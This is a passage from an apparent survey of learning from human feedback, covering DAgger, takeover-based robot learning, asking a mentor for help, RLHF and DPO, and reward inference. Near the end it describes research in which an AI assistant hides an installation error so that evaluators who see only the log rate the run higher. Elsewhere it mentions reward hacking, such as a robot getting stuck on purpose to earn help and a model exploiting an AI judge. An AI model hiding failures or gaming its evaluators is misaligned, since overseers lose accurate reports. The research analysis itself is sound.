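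Advisers may also know that they are guessing. Dagenais and David (2024), in *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most methods of this kind assume correct advice, and that a probability of 50% is a poor way to express ignorance. They ask instead for an opinion made up of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. The learner converts it into a probability with the help of a base rate a, the probability it would assume without any advice:

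$$P = b + a\,u$$

For a choice among four directions, the base rate is 25%. An adviser who knows nothing has u = 1, which gives 25%, so the advice has no effect on the learner. If the same adviser had to answer "50%", the learner would treat that as a recommendation. An adviser who is half sure that a direction leads into a hole has d = 0.5 and u = 0.5, which gives 12.5%.

In their tests with simulated and human advisers, even uncertain advice improved learning. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025) applied the method to software engineering, where a program has to find long sequences of changes to a design. Advisers write short entries that give a location and a rating from −2 to +2. Dagenais and David argue that an early guess can help more than a certain answer that arrives late, since a learner makes most of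 its mistakes at the start. But the method can discount advice only for the doubts an adviser reports, and the owner who is certain that hurrying is safe would report none.

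## Deciding when to ask for help and when to step in

Advice and corrections take somebody's time, so a learner that depends on them needs a rule for when to get them. Sometimes the training schedule sets the times in advance. Otherwise, either a person watches the learner and decides when to step in, or the learner decides when to ask.

### DAgger and the cost of labels

A cloned policy has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting such examples on purpose. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works in rounds:

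1. The expert does the task, and the learner trains a policy on the recorded states and actions.
2. The learner runs its policy, mistakes included, and records the states it reaches.
3. The expert says what they would have done in each of those states.
4. The learner adds the answers to all its earlier data, trains a new policy on everything, and goes back to step 2.

In early rounds, the expert can also choose the action at some steps, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with states a better one would never visit.

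Suppose a task has H steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of them. If the learner has measured ε only on the expert's own runs, the older theory of cloning allows an extra cost of up to H²ε. DAgger measures ε on the states the learner itself reaches, and the bound becomes

$$\text{cost}(\text{learner}) - \text{cost}(\text{expert}) \;\le\; u\,H\,\varepsilon$$

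where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. To prove this, start with a run that the expert controls throughout, and hand the steps over to the learner one at a time, beginning with the first. A handover raises the cost only if the learner disagrees with the expert at that step, and then by at most u. There are H handovers.

With 100 steps and an ε of 1%, the bound for cloning is 100, the highest cost possible. If the expert can recover from any single mistake at a cost of 3, the bound for DAgger is 3. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, u can be as large as H and the advantage disappears. The two methods can also have different values of ε, because DAgger trains the policy to match the expert in a wider range of states, which may be harder.

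Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human expert supplied the correct steering. A policy trained only on the expert's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were all alike and contained no examples of recovering from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15.

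Each round covered one lap and required about 1,000 labels. The controller steered five times a second, so 15 rounds come to about 50 minutes of continuous labelling at the speed of play. A second experiment, on Super Mario Bros., used 5,000 labels per round for 20 rounds. A person would have needed more than five hours for that, but the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state.

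These results are consistent with Foster and colleagues' proof that interaction has no general advantage over cloning, because the proof applies only if the family of policies contains the expert's own. The kart's controller was a linear function of pixel colours, which probably can't reproduce a human's driving.

### Taking over from the robot

Labelling is awkward in fast tasks, since the expert has to say how they would steer a car that doesn't respond to their steering. HG-DAgger, a 2018 variant of DAgger by Kelly and others, lets the person watch and take the controls when the robot does badly. The robot then learns to copy what the person did while in control. This needs fewer labels, but somebody has to watch the whole time, and the robot copies the person's poor corrections along with the good ones.

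In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to slam on the brakes, when it should learn to stay out of such situations. Their method instead treats each human takeover as a sign of a mistake, so nobody has to write a reward function for the task. The robot's last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and a reinforcement learner looks for behaviour that leads to as few takeovers as possible.

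In one simulated test, a robotic hand had to turn a pen to a given position. The experts that stepped in were programs of varying skill. A score of 100 indicates a very good policy.

| Expert's own score | RLIF, expert steps in when the robot does badly | RLIF, expert steps in at random | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| About 40 | 81 | 34 | 60 |
| About 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |

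An expert who could barely do the task still trained a fairly good policy. But these experts were unusual in that they made corrections with their own weak policy, while a separate value function, which could be much better, determined when they stepped in. As the researchers made that value function less accurate, the learner's results got worse. RLIF therefore suits people who, like the sports coach, are better at judging than performing.

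The theory has the same character. Let V\* be the value of the best policy, V_own that of the policy the expert uses for corrections, and V_judge that of the policy the expert has in mind when judging the robot. Then

$$V^{*} - V_{\text{RLIF}} \;\le\; \min\{V^{*}-V_{\text{judge}},\; V^{*}-V_{\text{own}}\} + \frac{\delta\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

where δ is the loss that the expert tolerates before stepping in and ε measures how often the learner disagrees with the expert's policies. The corresponding bound for DAgger contains only V_own. If the best policy is worth 10, the expert's standard 9 and the expert's own performance 6, the first term is 1 for RLIF and 4 for DAgger.

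With a real robot arm and a human operator, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance. It reached a 100% success rate after 20 minutes, including resets and computing. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate.

Some of the same researchers then built HIL-SERL, a system for harder tasks, which Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. It does use a task reward, from a classifier that recognises success in camera images. The operator first spends about five minutes collecting examples for the classifier, then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. During training, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse whenever the robot gets stuck or runs into trouble. The system stores these corrections twice, so the learner draws on them more often, but the value it assigns them still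 depends on whether they lead to success.

| Task | Training time | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% |
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 hours | 41% | 100% |
| Pick up a USB cable and plug it in | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% |
| Pass an object from one arm to the other | 2.5 hours | 79% | 100% |
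| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 hours | 2% | 100% |

Both methods had the same number of training episodes and a similar number of interventions. Each success rate comes from 100 trials, so a method with a perfect score could still fail up to about 3% of the time. The hours include robot motion, computing and pauses, and the operator was at the controls for only part of them. In the plotted training runs, the operator's takeovers became shorter and rarer under HIL-SERL until they stopped, but they didn't steadily decline under HG-DAgger.

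Corrections made more difference than extra demonstrations. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the same learner inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never fitted the dashboard. It did learn to flip an object in a pan every time, so some tasks don't need corrections. Correcting the robot would have been impractical while it learned to whip a block out of a Jenga tower, so the researchers relied on 30 demonstrations for that task.

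Luo, Xu and colleagues found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise left it to explore. They warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success. Early in training, this makes the learner overestimate the value of the states in which the takeovers began, because the operator completed the task from there.

### When the person stepping in is not an expert

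HIL-SERL's perfect record depended partly on a small workspace. In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) let objects move by up to 30 cm in each direction, where earlier tests had allowed less than 10 cm, and put no limits on how the gripper could turn. One of their tasks was to hang a decorative knot on a hook, which human operators also found fiddly. After equal training, HIL-SERL failed all 15 trials, while HG-DAgger succeeded 53% of the time. HG-DAgger had done better earlier in training but got worse as it copied more of the operators' clumsy corrections.

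Their own method, SiLRI, succeeded every time. It estimates how consistent the operator is in each state and keeps the robot close to the operator only where the operator is consistent:

$$\lVert a_{\text{robot}}(s) - a_{\text{operator}}(s) \rVert \;\le\; \kappa\,\sigma(s)$$

Here a_operator(s) is the operator's average action, σ(s) is the spread of their actions and κ is a constant. The method enforces this limit with a weight λ(s) that rises when the robot exceeds it and falls otherwise. Imitation gets a share of λ/(1 + λ) in the robot's training objective, and the robot's own value estimates get the rest. At λ = 3, imitation gets 75% and the value estimates get 25%. Operators picked up the knot in much the same way each time, so the robot learned that part mostly by imitation. Their actions varied more when they had to be precise, so the robot relied on its own experience there.

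Zhao and colleagues also compared two operators on a task of pushing a T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average and the unskilled one 125. SiLRI settled at a success rate of about 74% with either operator. HG-DAgger averaged 63%, but the lower end of its confidence range fell to 40%. This is weak evidence, because there was only one training run per operator. SiLRI would also hold the robot close to a mistake that an operator makes every time, because consistent actions give a small σ.

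RLIF depends on people stepping in at the right moment, and until recently researchers had mostly tested that idea on simulated people. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, had eight participants supervise a simulated robot arm on three tasks. Across 24 training runs, they recorded about 200,000 steps, roughly 40,000 of them takeovers. RLIF's simulated experts usually step in when their own action is better than the robot's by more than some margin:

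$$Q(s, a_{\text{expert}}) - Q(s, a_{\text{robot}}) > \delta$$

The participants didn't behave like this. The robot's actions were about as good, relative to the best available action, just before a takeover as at other times. Takeovers came when the robot had made little progress over the last k steps:

$$V(s_t) - V(s_{t-k}) < \delta$$

A robot that hovers over a hole for ten seconds may never make a bad move, but a person watching will eventually lose patience and take over. This is a problem for a method like RLIF, which penalizes the last step before the takeover. Reinforcement learning can spread that penalty to earlier steps, but it has to work out which ones led to the takeover.

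Teegavarapu and colleagues then ranked six learning algorithms using simulated people who followed the progress rule. The ranking exactly matched their ranking with real people, while the other timing rules they tried produced rankings that matched less well. Six algorithms is a small sample, but the result gives anyone developing these methods in simulation a reason to prefer the progress rule.

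The participants' corrections were also worse than their ordinary demonstrations. Some steered the robot towards a different solution, such as grasping an object from the left when the robot was learning to grasp it from the right. Q-OIL therefore treats a correction as a suggestion worth trying, and gives a small bonus to each step that the person controls.

If the bonus counted towards predictions of future value, the robot would learn to get stuck so that somebody would help. With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the move that provoked a takeover would receive credit of 0.9. The robot that steps back and forth to collect praise has the same problem. Q-OIL avoids this problem by keeping two value estimates. One ignores the bonus and is used for all predictions of future value. The other adds the bonus to the current step only. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus has less influence.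 The method achieved success rates 10–50% higher than competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

Other researchers try to make better use of human time. *UniIntervene* (2026) trains a program to handle most interventions. It detects when the robot isn't making progress, picks a promising state from a memory of past interventions and steers the robot there. Human interventions fell by 57% and the average success rate rose by 8.6% compared with existing methods. The survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) describes IntervenGen, which generates extra corrective examples from a handful of real ones, and CR-DAgger, which lets the operator nudge the robot while it keeps moving. Nudging may avoid a problem that *ROVE* (2026) mentions with robotic hands. If the operator's hand doesn't match the robot's posture at takeover, the robot can jerk and may behave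 worse afterwards.

### Asking a mentor when a mistake could be final

With takeovers, somebody has to keep watching the robot, and it still learns partly by making mistakes. A surgical robot can't learn this way. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that has to recognise for itself when it needs help.

At each step t the learner faces a situation s_t and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action they would take. Each action has a payoff μ_t(s_t, a_t) between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through all H steps is the product of the payoffs. The learner's regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and its own:

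$$\text{Regret} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \mu_t(s_t, m(s_t)) \;-\; \prod_{t=1}^{H} \mu_t(s_t, a_t)$$

where m(s) is the mentor's action in situation s. The learner never sees a payoff, because in real life we see whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. All its information comes from asking.

A robot that is 99.99% safe at every step has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps safely. In most learning theory, an algorithm succeeds if its average regret per step goes to zero, and by that standard 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps is a good result. But if each mistake carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, the learner has a 0.6% chance of surviving all 100. Plaut, Zhu and Russell want total regret, rather than just the average, to go to zero as the task gets longer. They also want the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to go to zero.

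To get anywhere, the learner must be able to apply an answer to more than one situation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume local generalization, which means that using the mentor's action from a similar situation s′ is nearly as safe as using the right one for s:

$$|\mu_t(s, m(s)) - \mu_t(s, m(s'))| \;\le\; L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Suppose the kitchen robot has asked how to carry a cup that is 80% full, and the next cup is 82% full. If L is 0.5, reusing the answer changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.5 × 0.02, or one percentage point. Without an assumption like this, any mistake could cause a catastrophe.

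Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that local generalization isn't enough to avoid catastrophe if a learner asks for help on a vanishing share of steps. In the worst case, its regret approaches 1 and it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe.

The proof uses situations that lie on a line from 0 to 1. Suppose the line has 30,000 sections, each with one safe action and one slightly dangerous one, and there is no pattern to which action is safe. The learner faces a million random situations and asks for help 1,000 times. It has no information about at least 29,000 of the sections, so it guesses wrong on about 480,000 steps. If each wrong guess has a 1 in 120,000 chance of causing disaster, the learner has about a 2% chance of surviving. Knowing L and all the situations in advance wouldn't help.

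The learner fails here because the mentor's policy could be any patchwork. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore assume that the learner knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and that the class isn't too rich. One measure of richness is the VC dimension. For policies that choose between two actions, this is the size of the largest set of situations for which the class contains a policy for every combination of choices. The class "carry the cup carefully if it is more than some fraction full" has a VC dimension of 1. For example, no policy in it handles a half-full cup carefully and a nearly full one carelessly. The patchwork class above has a VC dimension of 30,000.

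The guarantee holds if the VC dimension is finite and situations arise randomly enough that they don't concentrate on a few points. If an adversary can pick each situation exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure that counts how many mistakes the adversary can force on even the best learner. The cup rule fails this test because the adversary can always choose a cup between the fullest one the mentor carried quickly and the emptiest one they carried carefully.

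The algorithm combines a way of making few mistakes with a way of making each one cheap:

- It gives each candidate policy a weight and picks one at random, in proportion to the weights, to propose an action. Now and then it asks the mentor at random and cuts the weight of every candidate that would have answered differently.
- Before acting, it checks whether the mentor has ever recommended the proposed action in a similar situation. If not, it asks.

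Under local generalization, even a wrong action can add only a little risk if it passes the check. If the learner makes 100 such mistakes and each adds at most 0.01% to the risk, together they add at most 1%.

The guaranteed rates are slow. When a situation takes n numbers to describe, total regret over H steps shrinks as H^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of steps on which the learner asks shrinks as H^(−1/(4n+2)), leaving out constants and logarithms. That share falls to one in ten after a million steps when n = 1, but only after 10⁴² steps when n = 10. These are upper limits, and a learner could do much better in an easy environment.

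### When actions change what comes next

In the 2024 model, regret compares the learner with the mentor in the same sequence of situations, so it doesn't count the further harm of being in a worse situation after a disastrous action. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to MDPs in which some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the learner.

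Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a choice between two doors, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that has to find out by trying may be stuck behind the wrong door for good. Under some definitions, it incurs no regret after that, because no action there makes any difference. They instead run the mentor and the learner separately from the same starting state and compare their total rewards.

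They split the gap in reward into the loss from taking worse actions than the mentor would in the states the learner reaches, and the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would. For the second part, local generalization has to apply to transitions, so that borrowing the mentor's action from a similar state leads to similar next states. Then a learner that avoids catastrophe well enough can't drift far from the states the mentor would have reached. If its total regret in the catastrophe problem is at most r (measured with sums of payoffs instead of products), it loses at most (H + 1) × r of reward. If r goes to zero, the loss per step does too.

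Both the average regret and the rate of asking now shrink as H^(−1/(2n+2)). The rate of asking falls to one in ten after 10,000 steps when n = 1, and after 10²² steps when n = 10. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two states are, has to see the whole state, and takes a lot of computation. They suggest that starting from recorded demonstrations could greatly reduce the need to ask.

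### Bayesian learners that ask for help

Earlier work on asking for help, including papers by Cohen and Hutter (2020) and Kosoy (2019), mostly used Bayesian inference. The learner assigns probabilities to hypotheses about how the world works and uses its uncertainty to decide when to ask. Plaut, Zhu and Russell object that this requires a prior that includes the true world, or something close to it, and a posterior that the learner can compute. Their own algorithm instead measures distances between situations, but it also needs the class of policies, which may be as hard to specify as a prior.

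Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues write that Cohen and Hutter concentrate on safety and give guarantees on reward that don't account for the lasting effects of earlier errors. Kosoy gives a guarantee on reward in worlds with irreversible actions, but only for a finite number of states and hypotheses. Kosoy's learner can eventually outperform its mentor, approaching the best possible reward as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes, even if rarely, takes the best one.

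### A poor mentor and an unfamiliar one

The guarantees in the two papers by Plaut and colleagues compare the learner only with the mentor. Suppose the mentor is the owner who hurries and breaks one mug in ten, and that breaking a mug is the catastrophe. The mentor's chance of carrying 100 mugs without breaking any is about 0.003%, so a robot that breaks the first mug it touches has a regret of only 0.003%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell reply that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

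The learner must also know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. This assumes little about the mentor, since it doesn't involve goals or a value for β. But it does assume that the mentor follows one fixed rule and that the designer's list includes it. If the list contains only rules about how full the cup is, and the owner also considers whether children are in the room, the guarantee no longer applies.

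## Reading occasional feedback through a model of the person

A learner with a model of the person can treat occasional feedback as evidence about what that person wants. In the best-known method of this kind, people choose which of two attempts they prefer.

### Learning a reward function from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but not demonstrate, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. A person watches two clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them. The learner assumes that every step in a clip has a hidden reward r̂, and that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total:

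$$\hat{P}(\text{clip 1} \succ \text{clip 2}) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

This is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1. If the predicted totals are 3 and 2, the person should prefer the first clip 73% of the time.

Training consists of three processes that run at the same time:

1. The policy acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains it to maximise the predicted reward.
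2. The system picks pairs of clips from the recordings and sends them to a person.
3. A neural network, the reward model, adjusts r̂ to make the person's answers as probable as possible.

People sometimes press the wrong button. If two clips' predicted total rewards differ by 10, the formula gives the worse clip a 0.005% chance of being chosen, so a single slip adds 10 to the reward model's loss and can distort its predictions. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The worse clip then always has at least a 5% chance, and the same slip adds only 3.

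On eight simulated robotics tasks, a learner trained on 700 answers nearly matched one that had the true reward function. Answers from people were usually only slightly less useful than those of a program that always chose the clip with more true reward. Seven Atari games took 5,500 answers each, with mixed results. In Q\*bert, the learner with human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat a learner that had the true reward, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking another car. The backflip took 900 answers and less than an hour of an author's time. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated $36 of labour at the US minimum wage and $25 of computing, so reducing the number of questions further would have saved little.

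The questions had to continue throughout training. When they all came at the start, the reward model had no data on the situations that the learner reached later. In Pong, this sometimes produced a learner that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. DAgger addresses the same problem in behavioural cloning.

An answer to a two-way question carries at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters. A robot that doesn't know whether its owner minds breakages learns nothing by asking whether they like having mugs in the dishwasher. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the clips they disagreed about most, but on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random. In Bıyık's *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), the robot instead calculates how much information it can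 expect from each question and asks the one it expects to learn most from.

### Human and AI preferences in language models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same idea to language models, with people comparing two answers to a prompt instead of two clips. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces how the procedure has changed. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT in three stages. The language model first learned to imitate answers that people had written. Next, a reward model learned from people's comparisons. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to score well on the reward model.

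By 2024, open recipes such as Tülu 3 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. DPO defines the reward of an answer y as

$$\hat{r}(y) = \eta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where π_ref is the language model before this stage and η is a constant. It puts this reward into the comparison formula and adjusts the policy π until the formula predicts people's choices. With η = 1, suppose training doubles the probability of one answer and halves that of the other. The formula then predicts that people prefer the first answer 80% of the time. DPO therefore makes the same assumption about people as RLHF with a reward model.

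Preference training is now one stage among several. Since 2025, reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers, has played a much larger role. In 2026, some developers train separate specialist models for areas such as maths and coding, then combine them in a single model. DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra each draw on more than ten specialists. The combined model writes its own answers, and training moves its probability for each word or word fragment towards the relevant specialist's. This closely resembles DAgger with language models as the experts. Other 2026 models, such as GLM-5, go through several rounds of reinforcement learning.

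Preferences can cover qualities that no program can check, but collecting them from people is expensive. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a fairly small contract costing about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks. The comparisons should also involve answers from the model in training or a closely related one, so a team can't simply reuse old data. Many new projects use AI judges instead of people. Outsiders don't know how much of the preference data for the newest models comes from people rather than AI.

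Human preferences and AI judges can both teach a model bad habits. According to Lambert, human preferences can reward flattery and long answers, and the opening of an answer can influence the verdict too much. The technology publisher O'Reilly warns that an AI judge passes on its own biases and that a model in training can exploit the judge more easily.

Some recent methods try to state the reasons behind people's preferences. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) describes a method that writes several candidate rubrics, or lists of criteria, for each pair of outputs that a person has compared. The method checks whether each rubric leads to the same choice the person made, then has an AI judge apply the resulting rubrics to new outputs. But a rubric can favour the preferred answer for the wrong reasons. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this problem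 in a system that writes rubrics for supportive conversations. The system earns one reward when its rubric favours the answer people preferred, and another when the rubric gives most weight to the kind of support that answer used most.

### One formula for every signal

Comparisons are only one way in which people reveal what they want. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every signal as a choice. For each kind of signal, the designer specifies the set of options C that the person chose from, and a grounding ψ, which links each option to the robot behaviour it stands for. The person then chooses option c with probability

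$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(c)}[r(\xi)]\big)}{\sum_{b \in C} \exp\big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \psi(b)}[r(\xi)]\big)}$$

where ξ is a trajectory and r(ξ) its total reward. If an option could lead to several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward.

| Signal | Options the person had | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two attempts on display | The attempt itself |
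| Demonstration | Every trajectory they could have shown | That trajectory |
| Pushing the robot's arm | Every possible push | The planned path, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Switching the robot off | Pressing the button or leaving it alone | Staying put from then on, or carrying on |
| Instruction | Everything they might have said | All trajectories that fit the words |
| Praise or criticism | "Good" or "bad" | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |
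| State of a room | Every state the room could be in | The past behaviour that would have led to it |
| Reward function written by a designer | Every reward function they might have written | How the robot behaves with it during training |

A robot can infer more about what a person wants by considering the options they didn't choose. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but someone who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. The robot can also learn from the state of a room, even if nobody is trying to communicate. If a carpet beside a paved path shows no sign of wear, people have probably avoided walking on it, and the robot should too.

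To see how the formula treats two different signals, suppose the kitchen robot thinks that the penalty for a broken mug is equally likely to be 0, −20 or −200. Careful carrying is worth 9 in every case, and quick carrying is worth 9, 7 or −11. In one version of the story, the robot shows its owner a careful and a quick carry, and the owner prefers the careful one. In the other, the owner switches the robot off just as it sets out to carry a mug quickly. Switching it off is worth 0, since the mug stays in one piece but never reaches the dishwasher. With β = 1, the formula gives:

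| Penalty for a broken mug | Chance of preferring the careful carry | Belief after the comparison | Chance of switching the robot off | Belief after the switch-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 21% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| −20 | 88% | 37% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| −200 | Almost 100% | 42% | Almost 100% | 99.9% |

Each signal is a choice between two options, but the robot infers far more from the switch-off. It can infer from the comparison only that careful carrying is probably better than quick carrying. The switch-off suggests that quick carrying is worse than doing nothing, which is true only if the penalty is −200. The robot would be just as certain if the owner had pressed the button for an unrelated reason, such as a child running into the kitchen.

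If the owner gives several signals, the robot can multiply their probabilities, as long as the signals are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues point out that the owner's choice of which kind of signal to give is also informative, such as when they switch the robot off but could have corrected its movement.

### Which feedback teaches the most

A robot can use the same formula to choose what kind of feedback to request, by calculating which kind would reduce its uncertainty most. In Jeon and colleagues' experiments, demonstrations were best while the robot had little information about the reward, and comparisons were best later.

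*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain this pattern. Suppose a perfectly rational owner knows ten ways to carry a mug and demonstrates the best. The robot learns that this way is at least as good as each of the other nine, whereas a comparison of two ways gives it information about only one pair. But no number of demonstrations from the same starting point will show how the other nine rank among themselves. Comparisons can, because they can eventually cover all 45 pairs. The ranking matters if a drawer blocks the best way and the robot needs a substitute.

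Larian and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons narrow down the reward further than unlimited demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. With only five queries in a small grid world, demonstrations narrowed it down the most and emergency stops the least.

As with demonstrations, one environment may not be enough. If a kitchen contains no wine glasses, nothing the owner does there will show how much they mind breaking one. Larian and colleagues therefore propose a teaching method that first selects a few environments that together can reveal as much about the reward as all the available ones could, then selects feedback within them.

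They tested this on 50 small grid worlds and 50 mazes with lava, holding out 10 of each from the teaching. The rewards the robot learned worked perfectly in the new grid worlds and almost perfectly in the new mazes. With the same number of randomly chosen queries, the robot earned clearly less reward. In the mazes, it learned more from random emergency stops than from random comparisons, because the stops came just before it entered the lava, while two random paths rarely differed in how much lava they touched. The teacher in these tests already knew the true reward and never made a mistake, so the results show how much well-chosen feedback can convey under ideal conditions.

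In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six types of simulated feedback in ten environments, mostly simulated robots and driving tasks. The types were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. A description scores a whole group of similar situations and actions, as when an owner says that rushing with full cups is bad. For each type, the researchers trained reward models on 10,000 examples, then used those models to train policies.

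Other types of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. The two kinds of description generally did best, although demonstrations did better in a swimming task. When the researchers added errors to the feedback, reward models based on descriptions lost less accuracy than those based on ratings or comparisons. However, the simulation gave each description a score equal to the average true reward of its group. No person could be that precise, so descriptions from real people would probably do worse.

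A reward model that closely tracked the true reward didn't always lead to a good policy. For a simulated four-legged robot, the learned rewards were close to the true reward but the policies were poor. For a humanoid robot, it was the other way round. This is less surprising because very different reward functions can favour the same behaviour.

Metz and colleagues also averaged the predictions of all six reward models. The combination matched the best single type in one running task, but in a walking task it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes did worse. In preliminary tests, selected combinations did better than all six together.

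### When the learner is wrong about the person's options

For most signals, the learner has to guess what else the person could have done. In the switch-off example, the robot assumed its owner could only press the button or leave it alone. Suppose it assumes the owner could also have told it to carry the mug carefully. That would be worth 9, so switching the robot off would be a poor choice whatever the penalty. The formula then gives the −200 penalty a probability of 42% instead of 99.9%. If the owner never knew they could redirect the robot, the robot has largely ignored a serious warning.

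*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) illustrates the problem with a robot that watches someone buy peanuts. The supermarket sells an expensive pack with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain pack with more peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. The robot assumes that the shopper saw both, so it concludes that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

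Suppose the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper values the flashy pack 2 more than the plain one or 2 less. With β = 1, a single purchase makes the robot 88% sure that the shopper prefers the flashy pack, and five make it practically certain. But the purchases are no evidence of this preference, because the shopper noticed only the flashy pack and would have bought it either way.

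Freedman and colleagues measured the effect of such errors in grid worlds with patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best path among their real options, and the robot assumed the person had a different set of options. The table shows how much reward the robot lost compared with one that knew the real options. The "best option" is the best one across both sets, and a negative number means the wrong assumption happened to help.

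| Did the person have the best option? | Options the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too few | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too many | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some missing, some extra | −0.001 |
| No | Too many | 0.228 |
| No | Some missing, some extra | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row because the robot's error was often too small to change its behaviour. The high average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7.

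In these disasters, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Suppose a person can choose only between two long paths through lava and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot doesn't know about the other path and imagines several shorter, safer ones, the person seems to have picked the worst path available, so the robot infers that they like lava and long paths.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers assume too many options rather than too few. If the robot's list includes everything the person could really have done, it also includes whatever they rejected, which gives the robot some evidence of their true preferences. This wouldn't help with the peanuts, because the shopper had only one real option and rejected nothing. As another safeguard, when a person does something that isn't on the list, the robot can detect that the list is wrong and fall back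 on a safe policy.

The option sets in this experiment were mostly random, so the averages don't show how often real people would cause such errors. Freedman and colleagues also tested one bias that was more realistic. They assumed that people take the word "goal" to mean the end of the walk, and so consider only paths that finish there, even when another path would avoid the lava. This small misunderstanding reduced the robot's reward by 0.666.

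### When evaluators cannot see everything

People can also misjudge options because they see only part of what happened. If evaluators see everything and follow the Boltzmann formula with a known β, enough comparisons determine the total reward of every run up to a constant, and so determine the best policy. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, show how this guarantee fails when evaluators see less. In one of their examples, an AI assistant installs software while its evaluator reads only the log. If an installation fails, the assistant can suppress the error message. An evaluator who sees no error may prefer that run to one in which the assistant reports the failure.

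Lang and colleagues assume that evaluators form a belief about what happened and compare runs by the reward they expect under that belief. If B(ξ | o) is the probability that they give to run ξ after observing o, then the run appears to be worth

$$G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_{\xi} B(\xi \mid o)\, G(\xi)$$

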